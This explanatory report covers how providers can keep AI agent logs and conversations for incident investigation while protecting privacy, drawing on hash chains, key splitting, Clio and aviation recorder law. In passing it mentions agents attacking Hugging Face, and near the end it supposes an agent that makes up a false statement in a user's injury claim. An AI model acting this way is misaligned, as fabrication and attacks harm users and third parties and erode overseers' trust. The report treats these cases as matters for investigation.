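A provider has several options between storing every conversation in readable form and storing nothing. Technical options change what a record contains or who can open it, and legal ones limit what people may do with it.

### Separating actions from conversation

A provider can keep an agent's action log for longer than the conversation that led to the actions. In the case of the agent that paid for an expensive eye test because of an old note about price, a log kept for a year would show what the agent had done even after the chat had expired.

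Deciding how much detail the log needs is hard. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard requires agents' logs to include the action requested, but not details such as an email's recipient. Leaving out recipients is good for privacy, but then the log can't show that an agent sent a medical letter to the wrong person. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, recommends recording the version of the agent's memory, or its full text if the agent can rewrite it. In the eye-test case, that would preserve the note about price.

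*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) splits each event in two. A short record holds the time, the name of the tool and a digital fingerprint of the details. The details are encrypted and stored separately, with a different key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. But even the short records could show that someone used a therapy-booking tool every Tuesday.

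The recorder also leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy. With this recorder, METR's investigators would have known what the agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, but not why they did it.

### Detecting a changed log

A company whose agent made an expensive mistake has a motive to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from data. In a chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it, so changing one entry changes every later hash. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

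Suppose an agent's log contains three payments. This example uses a toy hash that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0. Later, someone changes the second payment from $240 to $90.

| Payment | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | $45 | 45 | $45 | 45 |
| Eye clinic | $240 | 55 | $90 | 05 |
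| Taxi | $30 | 15 | $30 | 65 |

If the forger changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates the hash for the eye clinic gets 05, while the log still has 55. A careful forger would recalculate all the hashes to make the log consistent again, but the final hash would then be 65. Anyone outside the company who wrote down the original final hash, 15, could tell that the log had changed.

Someone could easily alter an entry without changing this toy hash, because $340 gives the same last two digits as $240. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash.

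The method therefore requires someone outside the company to hold a copy of the final hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that a log run by the operator alone still requires people to trust the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, for $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests on simulated agent activity, their system caught every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms.

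A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao proposes comparing the log with records that the agent doesn't write. In an invented example, a firm promises that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm", and the mail server shows a delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no approval on file. The agent's log alone, however well sealed, would not have shown whether the firm kept its promise. In the eye-test case, the user's card statement could be the independent record.

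A system can also delete content without breaking its hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) calculates each row's hash from a fingerprint of the content, then encrypts the content and stores it separately. When the retention period ends, the system clears the content but leaves the row, so an auditor can still check the chain.

The remaining fingerprint can still confirm a guess about the deleted content. Someone who suspects that the user typed "I have had panic attacks since the accident" could hash that sentence and look for a match. Designers can prevent this by mixing a random value into each fingerprint and deleting that value along with the content.

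### Keeping records longer after an incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. It also allows longer storage from the start in riskier settings, such as when an agent can access a user's shopping accounts or helps with financial decisions.

The event that triggers longer storage can determine whether a record survives. In the eye-test case, if the provider had kept logs for 30 days and extended that limit only after a complaint, the log of the April booking would have been deleted before the user noticed the charge in June. The log would have survived if any payment by an agent had triggered longer storage.

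But a trigger can't save records that have already expired, and the conversation behind the note about price would have expired before the agent paid for anything. To save it, the provider would have to keep the source of each memory for as long as the agent can use that memory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that even the six-month minimum in the EU AI Act may end before anyone notices a slow-building attack.

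This design also relies on whoever decides when to extend storage. A company could fail to extend it when the records would be embarrassing, or define "incident" so broadly that it keeps almost everything. The design also doesn't help with customers who have zero data retention. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, and suggest strict rules on who is eligible for zero retention so that fewer people can misuse it.

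### Splitting the key

Storing the log for a long time is less dangerous if no one can read it on their own. A provider could encrypt it and divide the key among, say, a safety investigator, a privacy regulator and a group representing users, so that any two of them together could open it.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several holders. For example, the line y = 7 + 4x can encode the key 7, because its height is 7 where x is 0. Each holder gets one point on the line: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one holder can't, because countless lines pass through a single point. Requiring three holders instead of two means using a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about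 the key.

When any two of three key shares can open the log, a thief or curious employee with only one share learns nothing. But two holders can conspire, and if two lose their shares, nobody can ever open the log. A court could also order two holders to cooperate, so splitting the key makes compelled access slower and more visible but doesn't prevent it. Putting holders in different countries would slow it further, along with legitimate investigations.

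Users would also have to trust that the provider hadn't kept a readable copy or the whole key, unless the model ran in a trusted execution environment.

Once the holders combine their shares, they can open everything the key covers, so each key should cover very little. *Agent Flight Recorder* has a similar weakness because its separate keys all come from one key for the whole batch of events. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtains the batch key with a subpoena can read the entire batch.

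### Studying conversations in bulk

Some safety questions concern patterns across many users, and researchers can study these without reading individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
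3. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that reveals private information.

Clio was 94% accurate in reconstructing the mix of topics in nearly 20,000 invented chats. It has also exposed misuse that nobody could have seen in a single chat, including a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce search-engine spam.

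But when Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. The version that catches offenders therefore protects privacy less. Neither version would help investigators explain the eye test, because Clio finds patterns across many conversations and misses rare events.

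Outside researchers have now used the tool, renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. They saw only descriptions of groups of conversations and each group's share of the total. Anthropic acknowledges that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can check the groups against the chats. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected bad wording had produced misleading groups.

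Evidence on how well the tool protects users' privacy is mixed. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and the team could not. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports an attack on a local copy of Clio that recovered the medical history from up to 65% of invented medical chats. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical against the real system.

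### The cockpit voice recorder

None of these technical designs stops a court from demanding whatever remains readable. The closest precedent for a legal limit is the cockpit voice recorder, which automatically records over old audio, while the law protects the audio that remains.

A cockpit voice recorder runs whenever the aircraft has power and continually overwrites its oldest audio. A crash normally cuts the power, which preserves the most recent audio. After a less serious incident, the crew can preserve it by switching the recorder off on landing. U.S. airlines must keep the recording for at least 60 days if they have to report the event immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

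The U.S. Code forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit audio but requires it to publish the parts of the written transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. This lets the public learn why a plane crashed without hearing the pilots' last words.

The U.S. Code also bars litigants from getting the recording through discovery unless a judge reviews it privately and finds that the transcript isn't enough for a fair trial. The judge must then limit the recording's use to that case and seal it if it becomes evidence. Nobody can use the NTSB's accident report in a lawsuit for damages, although the agency's regulations let litigants use its investigators' factual reports. The discovery limits do not mention search warrants.

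For decades, investigators' main complaint was that cockpit voice recorders overwrote their recordings too soon. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the pilots' conversation. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) reports that the NTSB listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and at least 14 more by January 2024.

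The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule raises the minimum recording time from two hours to 25. Pilots and their unions objected that longer recordings could leak, that airlines could use them to discipline crews, and that prosecutors could use them in criminal cases. They also expected investigators to hear conversations from earlier, unrelated flights. Some warned that crews would censor themselves, which could cause accidents.

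The FAA replied that its regulations already forbid it from using the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, and that the safety benefit outweighed the privacy cost. But it said it has no authority over what airlines do with a recording once they get it back, so its reply offers little to pilots who fear their employer more than the government.

The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August 2026, sets out the timetable. The requirement already applies to airliners built since 16 May 2025. It will apply to other new aircraft in February 2027 or February 2029, depending on weight, and existing airliners must comply by 16 May 2030.

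### Hospital reports and research data

Two other American laws protect sensitive records so that people will share them. In 2005, Congress created a privilege for patient safety work product, the reports and analyses that hospitals and other healthcare providers prepare for outside patient safety organisations, which look for patterns in medical errors. Congress wanted hospitals to report mistakes without giving evidence to people who might sue them.

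A certificate of confidentiality protects people who take part in research. Congress introduced these certificates in 1970 for studies of drug use. In *People v. Newman* (1973), a witness to a killing thought she had seen the gunman at a methadone clinic, and prosecutors demanded photographs of the clinic's patients. New York's highest court let the programme's director refuse. Since 2017, the National Institutes of Health has automatically issued certificates for studies it funds that collect sensitive information about identifiable people. Other researchers can apply for one.

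| | Patient safety work product | Certificate of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| What it shields | Reports and analyses prepared for a patient safety organisation | Information that could identify a research participant, including copies |
| What it doesn't shield | Medical records, bills and other original records | What participants themselves say when someone questions them |
| Main exceptions | A criminal court can obtain it if a judge privately finds that it contains important evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere; everyone who provided the care can agree to disclosure | The participant can consent; researchers can make reports that other laws require, such as of infectious disease, and share data for other approved research |

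The limits of both protections are disputed. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the hospital privilege doesn't cover incident reports that state law requires hospitals to keep. AI companies could face the same argument about incident reports that California or New York requires.

### Would these protections work for AI?

Applying the hospital privilege directly to AI assistants would protect the company's analysis of its own mistake but not the user's chats. A chat resembles a patient's medical record, which the privilege leaves open to discovery, so the driver's lawyers could still demand the message about panic attacks. Companies might investigate themselves more honestly, but injured users could find it harder to learn what the company knew.

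The certificate is a better model because it protects the raw information about a person, but it covers only information that researchers gather for a study. If a provider gave a chat to researchers who held a certificate, the certificate would protect their copy but not the provider's original. Any other stored copy would also be open to legal demands unless another rule protected it. A law for AI incidents would therefore have to cover the copies held by the provider, its business customers and the investigators.

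The cockpit rules come closest to giving investigators the records without exposing users, but they depend on an institution that AI lacks. The NTSB is an independent agency that must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States (*Annual Report to Congress 2025*, 2025), and it can issue subpoenas. No independent AI accident board has equal powers. METR's investigators, for example, relied on the transcripts that OpenAI gave them.

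Cockpit recordings are also narrower than an assistant's records, which can cover years of someone's private life. They capture at most a day or so of people doing their jobs, and most of the audio recovered after an accident concerns the flight.

A log may also contain both a user's confession and an agent's mistake. Suppose the user with panic attacks tells an agent, "I was looking at my phone when the car hit me, but I need to file the claim today." The agent files the claim and makes up a statement that the user was watching the road. Investigators need the user's message to see that the agent made this up, but the driver's lawyers want it to show that the user was partly to blame.

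Removing the confession from the investigators' copy would hide the agent's error. A law could instead let investigators read the message but forbid anyone to use it against the user. The driver would object that the trial was unfair without the message, and a judge applying the cockpit rules might agree. Even with a complete ban, the lawyers could question the user about the phone under oath.

### Proposals for AI investigators

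Engineers have made more progress on designing the recorder than lawmakers have on creating an institution to govern its use. *Agent Flight Recorder* and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* set out technical designs in 2026, but a tamper-evident log has no special protection from a subpoena.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed that Congress create a national system for reporting AI incidents. It argues that the existing databases, run by the OECD and a non-profit group, are too limited in scope and reliability for government use. Part of the problem, Ezell and colleagues explain, is that these databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include an agent's reasoning or the user's prompts. They want incident reports to contain redacted logs, with fuller versions available to investigators on request.

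Utah may try a voluntary approach. According to StateScoop, a framework developed with the Aspen Policy Academy calls for companies in the state's AI sandbox, a programme for testing products under supervision, to pledge to publish the findings of investigations, much as the NTSB does. The pledge would help outsiders learn from failures, but it wouldn't cover the logs behind the findings. Investigators would still need the company's permission to read those logs, and a litigant could still subpoena them.
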